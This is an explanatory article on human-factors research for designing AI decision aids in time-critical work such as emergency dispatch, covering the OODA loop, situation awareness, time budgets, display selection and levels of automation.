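# How AI decision-support tools are designed for people who must decide under time pressure

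## How people decide when time is short

AI decision-support tools are computer systems that help a person notice, interpret, decide or act, but leave at least part of that work to the person. Some sound an alert, while others summarise a situation on a display, recommend a course of action, or prepare an action for a person to approve. Pilots, emergency dispatchers, emergency doctors and military staffs work under deadlines after which even a correct decision no longer helps. Designers of tools for these workers draw on older research into how people decide quickly without AI. Much of that research describes a decision cycle, in which people repeatedly notice, interpret, decide and act, using the result of each round in the next.

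A woman might call an emergency line because her husband has collapsed in the kitchen. When the dispatcher asks, she says he isn't awake but is sort of breathing, in gasps. His heart may well have stopped. In the first minutes after a cardiac arrest, many patients take irregular, useless gasps, which clinicians call agonal breathing and callers easily mistake for normal breathing. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk her through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives.

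The American Heart Association's goals are for dispatchers to recognize a cardiac arrest within 60 seconds of the start of the call and for the first compression to begin within 90. Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues (2021), in *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*, audited recordings from a random sample of Swedish arrests in 2018. Dispatchers recognized the arrest after a median of 113 seconds, and the first compression under their direction came after a median of 240 seconds. Swedish dispatchers at that time had to ask whether the patient was breathing, but not whether the breathing was normal. Under the "no, no, go" procedure, the dispatcher assumes an arrest and starts giving instructions if the patient is not conscious and not breathing normally.

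Callers' language makes the judgement harder. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, sorted what callers said in 375 Western Australian calls into 23 categories. Ambulance crews confirmed an arrest in 22 of the 32 cases where the caller had said at some point that the patient was breathing, and in 7 of the 11 where the caller mentioned gasping. The sample included only calls that call-takers had treated as arrests, so a dispatcher cannot use these shares to estimate how likely an arrest is whenever a caller says "gasping". But they do show that some callers say a patient is breathing when the patient's heart has stopped. Alfsen, Møller and colleagues (2015), in *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls*, cite earlier studies in which the caller's emotional state and poor dialogue also affected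 recognition.

### Boyd's OODA loop

The best-known model of the decision cycle comes from air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot, named it the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, Boyd (2018) advised fighting at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's cycle. He reasoned that this would confuse opponents, who would overreact to some events and underreact to others because they could not form a mental picture that fit what was happening.

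On the emergency call, the dispatcher observes the caller's words, the sounds behind her and the address on the screen, then orients by working out what they mean. Next, the dispatcher decides on a course of action, which can include going back for more information, according to Blaha in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*. The dispatcher then acts by telling the caller where to put her hands. In his last sketch of the loop, from 1995, Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test. If the husband pushes his wife's hands away at the first compression, the hypothesis that he needed compressions was wrong, and his reaction is the dispatcher's next observation.

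The sketch has more connections than a circle would. Decisions and actions both feed back into observation. Orientation also guides observation and action directly, which Boyd called implicit guidance and control. For example, an experienced dispatcher who hears the word "gasping" starts listening for the gap between breaths before consciously choosing to. As Blaha points out, the result of an action can therefore change later decisions only after the person has observed it and fitted it into their understanding of the situation.

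Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. In slides available from Slightly East of New (2026), a website about his work, he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort. He described orientation as a continual cross-checking of impressions, which depends on genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. For example, a dispatcher who has heard agonal breathing before can recognize a cardiac arrest from the same sentence that leads a colleague without that experience to think the patient is breathing.

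Popular accounts leave out most of this. They usually show four arrows in a circle, a diagram that Boyd never drew, and conclude that "the shorter OODA loop always wins," which is how INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, words the typical oversimplification. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* offers an imaginary counterexample in which side B runs through its loops faster, but side A can monitor how B understands the situation and so controls the pace of events. On that reading of Boyd, A is the quicker side. Boyd left room for the simpler version, though. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was using the term by the mid-1970s without defining it in writing, and as late as 1989 he still described a straight sequence of four steps.

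A dispatcher who races through the scripted questions and takes "yes, he's breathing" at face value completes the loop quickly but gets the wrong answer, whereas asking one better question might save a minute. The dispatcher also has no opponent to confuse, which is one reason critics doubt how far the model applies outside combat.

### Situation awareness

Boyd's concept of orientation is broad. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) gave designers a model that is easier to test. It divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The dispatcher perceives that the man collapsed, does not respond and gasps, understands that these facts together point to a cardiac arrest, and anticipates that he will probably die before the ambulance arrives unless somebody starts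 compressions now.

Call-takers in Norwegian emergency centres described something similar, a "mental picture" of the scene, in the qualitative study *Exploring individual and work organizational peculiarities*. They had to combine this picture with triage guidelines, the ambulances available, the distance to hospital and the other calls waiting. All of this competes for attention and working memory (the small store in which a person holds information while using it), which Endsley identified as critical limits on situation awareness.

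Awareness can fail at any of the levels, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* includes Endsley's list of the ways it does. At the level of perception, information may be missing, hard to detect, misheard or forgotten. A person may also perceive everything correctly but interpret it with the wrong mental model or fall back on a default assumption. Anticipation can fail when, for example, someone expects a trend to continue longer than it does. The remedy depends on which level failed. Software that picks the gasps out of the audio could help a dispatcher who never heard them, but playing the sound more clearly will not help one who heard them and took them for breathing.

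People need not work through the levels in order, as Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* notes. A dispatcher may suspect a cardiac arrest from the word "collapsed" and then look for evidence about the patient's breathing. Other researchers have criticised the model and proposed alternatives. Endsley replies in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that the criticisms misread it.

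### Recognition-primed decision

Textbook decision theory has people list their options, score each one on several criteria and take the highest total, which is too slow when they have only a few seconds to act. When the psychologist Gary Klein set out to learn how fire commanders choose an action that quickly, the first chief he interviewed told him "I don't make decisions," according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

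For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers about 32 incidents, most of them difficult. The officers had 23 years of experience on average. The researchers reconstructed each incident as a timeline and marked a total of 156 points at which the officer could have done something else. The officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12 percent of these points. At 127 of the 156 points, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and so knew what to do. They estimated that they took less than a minute to decide at 78 percent of the points.

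From these accounts the researchers built the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, a person matches the situation to a familiar pattern, using cues, goals and a sense of what is causing what. The pattern supplies a usual response and expectations about what should happen next. If there is time and some doubt, the person imagines carrying out the response, then goes ahead, adjusts it, or drops it and tries the next one. Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* identifies as most critical the claim that experience lets people produce a plausible option as the first one they consider.

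In one rescue, a commander tested a plan by imagining it. An unconscious driver was trapped in a crashed car, and the crew called for hydraulic cutters, the standard method. The commander noticed that the roof supports had already snapped. He pictured the crew pushing the roof away and lifting the driver out, went through it again in his mind, and ordered it done. A commander's expectations matter as much as the response he chooses. In another incident, an officer sprayed what looked like the seat of a house fire and saw little effect, while the room grew very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute of their leaving, the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that he had noticed a mismatch with the pattern he expected.

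The study describes how experts decide, but the researchers did not set out to judge whether the choices were correct. They also relied on memories of the incidents and did not formally check that different coders would classify a decision in the same way. One of their cases shows how an expert's quick decision can go wrong. A commander rescuing a woman who hung from a highway sign considered four options one after another in under a minute and chose a ladder belt. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew below. A plain rope would have worked better, but he had not thought of using one.

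The model also depends on experience. A week-long fire at an oil pumping station was beyond anything the local officers had handled, and they deliberated over alternatives at 8 of 22 decision points, almost always in a group, compared with 10 of 134 in all the other incidents together. Cardiac arrests make up a very small share of emergency calls, so a dispatcher may have handled few of them. The Norwegian call-takers reported using their written medical index more often for major incidents such as arrests than for routine ones. An experienced dispatcher may recognise the gasping at once, picture the caller trying to drag her husband out from between the table and the wall, and tell her to start CPR where he lies, while a newer colleague may need the index to reach the same instruction.

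### Four stages a machine can take over

Human-factors engineers divide the decision work that a machine can do into four stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers choose the level of automation, or how much the machine takes over, separately for each stage. Software on the emergency line could transcribe the caller's words, estimate the probability of cardiac arrest, recommend compressions, or send the ambulance. The stages correspond only roughly to the OODA steps and the levels of situation awareness.

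| Stage of automation | OODA step | Level of situation awareness | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Observe | Perceiving | Software can capture a sound that the dispatcher never notices |
| Analysing information | Orient | Understanding and anticipating | Orientation includes a person's culture and past experience, and it steers all the other steps |
| Selecting a decision | Decide | None; awareness informs the choice | For an expert, recognising the situation often supplies the decision |
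| Carrying out the action | Act | None; the result gives the person something new to perceive | In Boyd's loop an action is also a test of the decision |

The second row causes the most trouble in design. A machine can finish its analysis in a fraction of a second and display "cardiac arrest, 80 percent", but the dispatcher may still not understand the situation, because they also have to read the number, interpret it and weigh it against what the caller is saying.

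### What time pressure does to judgement

Under time pressure, people focus on whatever seems most urgent and use less of the information in front of them. They also rely more on the first figure they see, an effect called anchoring. An emergency dispatcher, for example, may concentrate on calming the caller and miss the patient's gasps in the background, or may stop asking about breathing after a single "yes". If the screen showed a 20 percent probability of cardiac arrest early in the call, the dispatcher's own estimate may stay close to 20 percent even after the caller describes the gasping.

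Klein and colleagues found just three applicable studies of how time pressure affects decision strategies. In two of them, people trained in decision strategies performed better when they had enough time, but there was no evidence that the analytic approach helped when time was short. In the third, time pressure made people less able to apply their own decision rules. The evidence is thin and old, but it counts against giving a hurried dispatcher a table of options to score. Focusing on a few cues is not always harmful. The fire officers did well this way when experience had taught them which cues mattered, but got into difficulty when a situation differed from the one it resembled.

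A tool can make up for some of these weaknesses, but it also adds the risk of over-reliance, which means following the tool's advice when it is wrong. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own search for information and checking. Because of this bias, a dispatcher may act on a false alarm without asking the question that would have exposed it, or may overlook an arrest because the software raised no alert, even though the caller has just mentioned the gasping. A dispatcher with a 60-second goal also has little time to check the tool's output.

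Over-reliance can also occur without a lapse in vigilance, as when a dispatcher checks wrong advice carefully, cannot tell that it is wrong, and follows it. Frequent agreement with a tool does not prove over-reliance, because a dispatcher who always follows good software will mostly be right. To measure over-reliance, an evaluator needs cases in which the tool is wrong and someone knows the correct answer.

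## Measuring the time available and where it goes

A tool that speeds up the wrong step may do little to help people meet a deadline. Before deciding what to automate, designers can draw up a time budget by finding the deadline, timing each step of the current work, and locating the delay. The budget runs from the first available sign of a problem to the last moment when acting still helps, and it shows how much of that time each step takes.

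The time available starts when a sign can first be detected, which may be well before anyone notices it. On an emergency call about a cardiac arrest, it starts with the first gasp the dispatcher could have heard. The end point is often less clear. A professional body may set a target, such as the American Heart Association's 60 seconds for recognising a cardiac arrest, and in combat an opponent's actions may set the deadline. The patient's chance of survival falls as time passes, with no sudden cutoff at 60 seconds, so the target is a stand-in for the increasing harm of delay.

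The Swedish audit of emergency calls shows why it matters where the delay occurs. About two minutes seem to have passed between the dispatcher recognising the arrest and the caller's first compression, though this figure is rough because it is the difference between two medians. Software that recognises an arrest sooner would not shorten those two minutes. To shorten them, a designer would have to find out what happens in that time, such as moving the patient onto the floor.

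### Finding out how people spend the time

Recordings and computer logs show when the caller spoke and when the ambulance left, but not when the dispatcher first suspected a cardiac arrest. Researchers study such mental steps with cognitive task analysis, a family of mostly interview-based methods for finding out what experts notice, know and think about during complex work. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes one of the most widely used, the critical decision method, in which an expert goes over one difficult incident four times.

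The dispatcher who took the call from the kitchen would first tell the whole story with little interruption. The interviewer would then tell it back, the dispatcher would correct the mistakes, and together they would draw a timeline and mark the turning points. On the third pass, the interviewer would ask what the dispatcher heard at each turning point, what it seemed to mean, and what else the dispatcher considered doing. On the last pass, the interviewer would ask "what if" questions, such as how a novice would have handled the call. In one study of emergency commanders, the interviewer helped them find the turning points by asking which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need.

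The timeline matters most for a time budget. *Critical Incident Technique*, guidance from the US health research agency AHRQ, recommends recording the time and duration of each event, including thoughts and perceptions as well as physical events such as alarms. A timeline of the kitchen call might show that the caller said "sort of breathing" at 20 seconds and that the dispatcher first doubted it at 45. The recording might show only that the dispatcher spent those 25 seconds confirming the address.

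Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain how to use interviews with experts to find where a decision aid would help. Their questions cover how long a decision took, how much time pressure the expert faced, what information was missing, and where the expert had more information than they could combine. They argue that in fast-paced work such as controlling a fire, assessing the situation even slightly faster can greatly improve decisions. But they also say that aids are better suited to tasks with plenty of time than to tasks that need a quick response. This makes aids hard to design, because the steps that would benefit most from one may also be those where people have the least time to consult it.

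The interviews can also lead people to decide against building a tool. Klein and MacGregor gave a sponsor short case studies of how data analysts used their expertise, and the sponsor abandoned a planned expert system (software meant to reproduce an expert's reasoning) after reading them.

People have trouble recalling how long a decision took, though. When Klein and colleagues interviewed fire officers, many answered "immediately", which the researchers coded as less than a minute, although many later said it had been under 30 seconds. The researchers also had to infer most of the time pressure from the timeline. They kept time pressure separate from decision speed, since an expert may decide quickly just because the answer is obvious. Interviews like these can show that a dispatcher got stuck interpreting the caller's words, but a designer needs the recording to know whether that took 10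 seconds or 25.

These interviews also take a lot of time. Those with the fire officers generally lasted two hours, usually with two interviewers, and coding each incident took another three to seven hours. Riding along to fires was no more efficient, since serious ones were too rare to justify keeping observers on call. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) offers a shorter version for researchers new to a field, in which the expert walks through a recent case and corrects a timeline of it. Some design teams spend even less time. For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), researchers interviewed nine emergency doctors for 30 minutes each while refining two AI displays, and set aside 10 of those minutes for how the doctors currently made decisions. In 10 minutes, a doctor can describe what information they use but can hardly reconstruct an incident step by step.

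Researchers can observe decisions directly when they occur throughout the day. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied a desk in Wales where a clinician and an allocator monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send specialist teams to about 15 incidents. Before anyone built a tool, a researcher spent more than 50 hours getting to know the work, then 22 hours recording the pair's interactions on paper. The researchers identified three key decisions between the incoming list and the dispatch of a specialist team. They judged that AI assistance was most promising for the first, choosing which calls to open and read, which a designer who started with the dispatch decision might have overlooked.

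### A worked time budget

In an example with invented figures, a dispatcher has 60 seconds from the first sign of a cardiac arrest to giving the first instruction. Noticing the sign takes 15 seconds, interpreting it 25, deciding 10, and acting 15, for a total of 65. A new tool analyses the caller's words and cuts interpreting time by 15 seconds, but the dispatcher needs some time to check its output.

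| Step | No tool | Tool, 8-second check | Tool, 12-second check | Tool, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Interpreting | 25 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Checking the tool | 0 s | 8 s | 12 s | 0 s |
| Deciding | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Acting | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Total | 65 s | 58 s | 62 s | 50 s |
| Against the 60-second window | 5 s late | 2 s to spare | 2 s late | 10 s to spare |

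The tool saves the dispatcher 15 seconds on interpreting, but the check adds time. The dispatcher meets the deadline only if the check takes 10 seconds or less. An 8-second check is short enough, while a 12-second check leaves the dispatcher faster than before but still too slow. If the check takes 15 seconds, the tool saves no time. A designer who measured only the time saved on interpreting would miss the time added by the check.

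Skipping the check gives the shortest time in the table, but then nothing stops the dispatcher from acting on the tool's mistakes. Saving those 8 seconds has no benefit if only the 60-second limit matters, because the dispatcher would have finished in time anyway. If finishing sooner is always better, the designer has to weigh the time saved against the harm from the errors that a check would catch.

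### When to stop gathering information

The same comparison applies to any pause for more information. According to decision theory, waiting is worthwhile only if the expected gain from a better choice exceeds the loss from the delay.

Suppose that 20 more seconds of questions would raise the dispatcher's chance of choosing correctly from 0.70 to 0.80, and that a correct choice is worth 100 points more than a wrong one. The expected gain is 0.10 × 100, or 10 points, so the dispatcher should wait only if each second of delay lowers the score by less than 0.5 points. At 0.4 points per second, waiting loses 8 points and is worthwhile, but at 0.6 it loses 12, so the dispatcher should act.

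These figures treat the 20 seconds as a single block, which can mislead. Suppose delay loses 0.6 points per second, and the first 10 seconds raise the chance from 0.70 to 0.78 while the next 10 raise it only to 0.80. The first 10 seconds gain 8 points and lose 6, but the next 10 gain 2 and lose 6, so the dispatcher should ask one more question and then act. Looking only one step ahead can also mislead. If delay loses 0.4 points per second and the first 10 seconds raise the chance only to 0.71, they gain 1 point and lose 4. A dispatcher who judged by that step alone would stop, even though the full 20 seconds gain 10 points and lose 8.

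Somebody also has to estimate how much harm a delay causes. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (2013, first published in 1991) did this for medical emergencies by asking an expert to compare ordinary treatment after a given delay with an instant cure that carries some probability of immediate, painless death. The expert states the probability at which the two options seem equally good. Any increase in that probability when treatment comes at two minutes instead of one is the harm from the extra minute. Horvitz and Rutledge expressed this harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, and adjusted it for the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Rutledge, an emergency physician, supplied the judgements himself, so the figures reflect one expert's opinion.

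The value of acting then depends on when it happens. In their notation, the expected utility of action A at time t is

EU(A, t) = Σ p(H) × u(A, H, t)

where p(H) is the probability that the patient has condition H, and u(A, H, t) is the value of taking that action at that time if they do. Delay can therefore change which action is best. A dangerous treatment may be worth giving early on a moderate suspicion of serious disease. If the benefit shrinks while the danger stays the same, the doctor needs to be more certain before giving it later.

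People under pressure do not follow this rule exactly. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people decide once they have accumulated enough evidence, and that time pressure may lower the amount they require, making their decisions faster but possibly less accurate. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much is lost by waiting. In the example above, acting at 70 percent certainty is right if delay loses 0.6 points per second and wrong if it loses 0.4.

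### Deciding what to put on the screen

Displaying information that a computer already holds takes almost no resources, but reading it takes a person time. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013), a paper from 1995, describes a method that accounts for this reading time when choosing what to show flight controllers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston. These engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems on crowded screens of pressures, temperatures and other readings. If an engine seemed to fail while firing, they had to decide quickly whether to stop it. Letting it continue could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping it too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean.

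To decide whether to add a reading to the screen, the computer first estimates the probability of each fault from all the sensor data. It then works out what an expert would choose from the readings already on display, and what the same expert would choose after also reading the new one. Finally, it values both choices using the probabilities from the full data, and counts the delay from reading:

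net value of an item = value of the choice made with it, after the extra reading time − value of the choice made without it

Suppose that a controller would continue the burn on the current display, a choice worth 60 points on the full data. A pressure trend would persuade the controller to stop, which is worth 75 points if done at once. Reading the trend takes 4 seconds and each second costs 2 points, so stopping after reading it is worth 67. The net value is 7, and the computer should show the trend. If each second cost 5 points, the later stop would be worth only 55, and the computer should leave the trend out even though it is informative. A reading that would merely confirm the controller's choice has no benefit to set against the reading time. (These figures are invented too.)

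The method assumes an expert who reasons correctly from whatever is on the screen. For less experienced staff, Horvitz and Barry proposed a second measure that uses the probability that the operator will take each possible action. They asked expert trainers to model how trainees think, and the trainers started with the expert model and removed the distinctions that trainees tend to miss. The second measure took much more work, and only experts made decisions during live missions, so they favoured the simpler measure for Mission Control and saw the second as more useful for training.

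Vista-II, which NASA put into service in 1993, came before these measures. It listed possible faults by probability and ranked the available actions by expected utility. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes four of these actions: continuing the burn, stopping it, and switching to either of two backup configurations. The program showed a short summary while faults were unlikely and replaced it with a detailed list once the probability of any fault passed a threshold that the controller could adjust. Above a second threshold, it stopped updating the display, because some faults look convincing at first and then start to resemble something else. Freezing the display spares the controller from rereading it, but later evidence then can't correct an early mistake.

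Horvitz and Barry then used the simpler measure in a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, to highlight important readings in colour. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the system, but do not compare decision times or error rates with and without it. They also left it to future psychological research to measure how much reading delays a decision, although the trade-off depends on that number. A cruder form of their method can work without it, by showing extra information only when that information would change the best action.

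### What the sums leave out

A single deadline can hide a wide range of time limits. Suppose the dispatcher has 50 seconds for half of all patients and 70 for the other half. The average is still 60, but the 58-second process in the table is too slow for the first half, and would be even if it were 5 seconds faster. Of the options in the table, only skipping the check is fast enough for these patients, so a designer who looks at the average may not see how much pressure the dispatcher is under on some calls to trust the tool blindly.

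The budget also leaves out the dispatcher's other work. At the Welsh desk, each person had at least four screens, a tablet, a telephone and a radio, and Wilson and colleagues recorded an interaction every two minutes on average. A dispatcher who is on the radio for 10 seconds when the tool's answer appears will finish in 68 seconds instead of 58. The average rate does not show how much time such interruptions take, because the two people at the desk often anticipated each other's focus and were ready to discuss the same matter at the same moment, and they tended to stay with a call when it was close to a dispatch decision. Delay also affects other patients, since nearly 2,000 calls a day means a new one about every 45 seconds, and time spent on one call is not available for the others.

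People can sometimes act while they wait for more information. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) describes a more general model in which a person plans a sequence of actions, some of which gather information. A dispatcher can send an ambulance at once, keep asking about the patient's breathing, and recall the ambulance if it isn't needed. When an action is easy to reverse, it may be better to start it early and keep gathering information.

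Finally, the tool itself takes time to respond. Horvitz and Rutledge built a program called Protos that applied the stopping rule to its own calculations. It computed an upper and a lower limit for the probability of a disease and narrowed the gap step by step. Before each step, it estimated whether a more precise answer would be worth the delay. In a simplified case, Protos chose between a dangerous ventilation treatment for a life-threatening breathing problem and minor treatment for a mild reaction. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation. When the researchers assumed that delay was less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds, by which point it had proved that further calculation could not change the recommendation. A complete analysis also supported the 20-second answer, though Horvitz and Rutledge warn that this does not always happen. Faster methods already existed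 for networks of this size, so the exact times matter less than the principle that a more urgent case can justify a quicker, rougher answer to the same question.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, raise a similar problem because they generate an answer piece by piece. The user waits once for the first words and again for the rest. A designer can have the model put its conclusion first, so the user gets it sooner, or run the model while the dispatcher is asking the next question. Any remaining wait counts toward the time budget. In the example above, the dispatcher with the 8-second check has 2 seconds to spare, so a tool that takes 3 seconds to answer makes the dispatcher late.

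A tool can be fast enough on average and still delay some decisions. Suppose a model answers in 1 second on nine calls out of ten but takes 11 seconds on the tenth. Its average of 2 seconds just fits the time available, but on the slow call a dispatcher who waits for the answer finishes at 69 seconds, later than without the tool. Designers therefore need to measure the slowest responses under realistic load and decide in advance when the dispatcher should stop waiting and carry on without the tool.

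## Choosing which stages to automate, and how far

A time budget can show that a dispatcher spends 25 seconds interpreting a caller's words, but not how much of that work to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out the best-known procedure for deciding this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

### A procedure for setting levels

The designer takes one function at a time, identifies which of the four stages it belongs to, and proposes a level of automation for it. The designer then predicts how that level would affect people's workload and situation awareness, whether they would become complacent (checking a usually reliable machine too rarely), and whether they would lose the skill to do the work themselves. If the predicted effects look bad, the designer changes the level and checks again. After that, the designer considers how reliable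 the machine is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and may change the level again.

The usual scale of automation levels predates the procedure. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and Parasuraman and colleagues restated it in ten steps. The last column shows the scale applied to the call from the kitchen.

| Level | What the computer does | On the emergency call |
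|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The dispatcher decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Shows every instruction the dispatcher could give |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows two: start compressions, or ask about breathing again |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Suggests compressions |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Plays recorded instructions once the dispatcher presses a key |
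| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Plays them after five seconds unless the dispatcher cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Plays them and notifies the dispatcher |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Plays them and keeps a log that the dispatcher can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Plays them and notifies the dispatcher only of cases it rates as unusual |
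| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Handles the call without the dispatcher |

A busy dispatcher who does nothing stops the software at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

The scale mainly describes choosing and carrying out an action. For the two information stages, designers use a rougher range from low to high. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) gives the example of a cockpit collision-avoidance aid. An aid that automates little of the assessment displays all nearby aircraft, while one that automates more displays only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat. The aid can also help with the decision, either by offering a choice, such as climbing or turning left, or by telling the pilot to climb.

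A tool's profile is its set of levels across the four stages. The software for cardiac arrests might have this one:

| Stage | Level | What the software does | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | Transcribes the call and marks possible gasps | Listens to the caller and asks questions |
| Analysing information | High | Estimates the probability of an arrest and highlights the words behind the estimate | Judges whether the estimate fits the call |
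| Selecting a decision | Level 4 | Suggests compressions above a set probability | Accepts or rejects the suggestion |
| Carrying out the action | Low | Opens the script for compressions | Talks the caller through them |

Suppose the designer had first proposed level 6 for selecting the decision. The dispatcher's workload might fall, although watching a countdown also takes attention. Situation awareness would probably suffer, because the dispatcher would no longer have to work out what the gasps meant. After months of correct starts, the dispatcher might stop checking. Because arrests make up so few calls, a new dispatcher might hardly ever practise recognising one unaided.

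A patient whose arrest is missed will probably die, which is a reason to have the software suggest compressions. But compressions can injure a patient whose heart is beating and distract from the actual problem, which is a reason to leave the decision with the dispatcher. At level 4, the software makes the suggestion and the dispatcher decides. The same tool can use a different level for another function. An ambulance is easy to recall, so the software might send one at level 7 and inform the dispatcher afterwards.

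NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) adapted the idea to Boyd's OODA loop. They argued that designers needed to know how autonomous each function should be, and objected that the literature treated complete autonomy as the goal of every system. Their scale has eight levels for each of the loop's four steps, so a spacecraft function can have a high level of autonomy for observing and a low one for deciding. They built an assessment tool around the scale and applied it to a NASA project called SMART.

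### What happens as automation increases

Both methods depend on predicting how people will respond to more automation. Researchers often combine stages and levels into a single ranking, the degree of automation (DOA), but it cannot order every pair of systems. For example, a display that picks out the single most threatening aircraft has a high level of automation at an early stage, while an aid that offers two manoeuvres has a low level at a later stage, so neither can be ranked as more automated.

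More automation might help while the machine works and do more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers compared rankings using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Suppose an experiment tests four degrees of automation, and people do better with each increase except the last, which drops their performance to between that of the second and third degrees. People do better with more automation in five of the six possible pairs of conditions and worse in one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1, when people do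 worse with more automation in every pair, to 1, when they do better in every pair. The researchers treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, calculated tau for each experiment, and averaged the results.

| What the researchers compared with the degree of automation | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
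| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off appeared on average, but the individual experiments varied a lot. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Workload fell in six of the 12 but rose in two. Tau also measures only how consistent an ordering is, so it would be the same whether the extra automation saved a second or half a minute.

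The researchers then selected six experiments that compared help with analysing information against help with selecting an action. The average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They concluded that the risk rises most sharply when a machine starts choosing what to do. They reasoned that people who choose an action themselves remember and understand the situation better, so they can take over more easily. The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because at least three of the six experiments have no result for performance after a failure.

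Wickens describes one of the 18 experiments in more detail. People moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles using three camera views. They steered entirely by hand, steered by hand along an orange line that showed the correct path, or had an autopilot follow the line for them. The automation worked perfectly for six trials. On the seventh it had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning about nearby obstacles failed too. People were fastest and most accurate with the autopilot while it worked, but they performed worst with it on the seventh trial. The line alone had also helped, and it did little harm when it was wrong.

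An experiment with a weapons task also supports leaving the final choice to the person. In one condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand.

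Still, a tool that only directs attention can also fail badly. In an experiment on simulated air traffic control, 192 people used software that highlighted conflicts between aircraft, software that resolved them, or both, and the automation failed once. When it failed, participants who had only the highlighting were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the conflict than those who had only the resolving software. They had apparently come to rely on the highlighting to know where to look. A dispatcher could also stop listening for gasps once the software starts marking them. When participants had both kinds of help and only the resolving software failed, they noticed about 24 seconds sooner than those who had only the resolving software.

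### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, looked at those four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another, and made no difference in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found a loss. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the meta-analysis might help designers predict performance on simple tasks, but saw little basis for applying it to complex work.

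These four experiments are also weak evidence against the trade-off. Endsley later pointed out that one had six participants, another had three per condition, and several of the non-significant results were in the direction expected under the trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. Eight crews used a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through written procedures, at four degrees of automation from manual upwards. While the crews were testing the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The fault mattered again during a later disturbance and when the reactor shut down, and each time the crew needed to close a backup valve quickly. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but the study found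 no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault.

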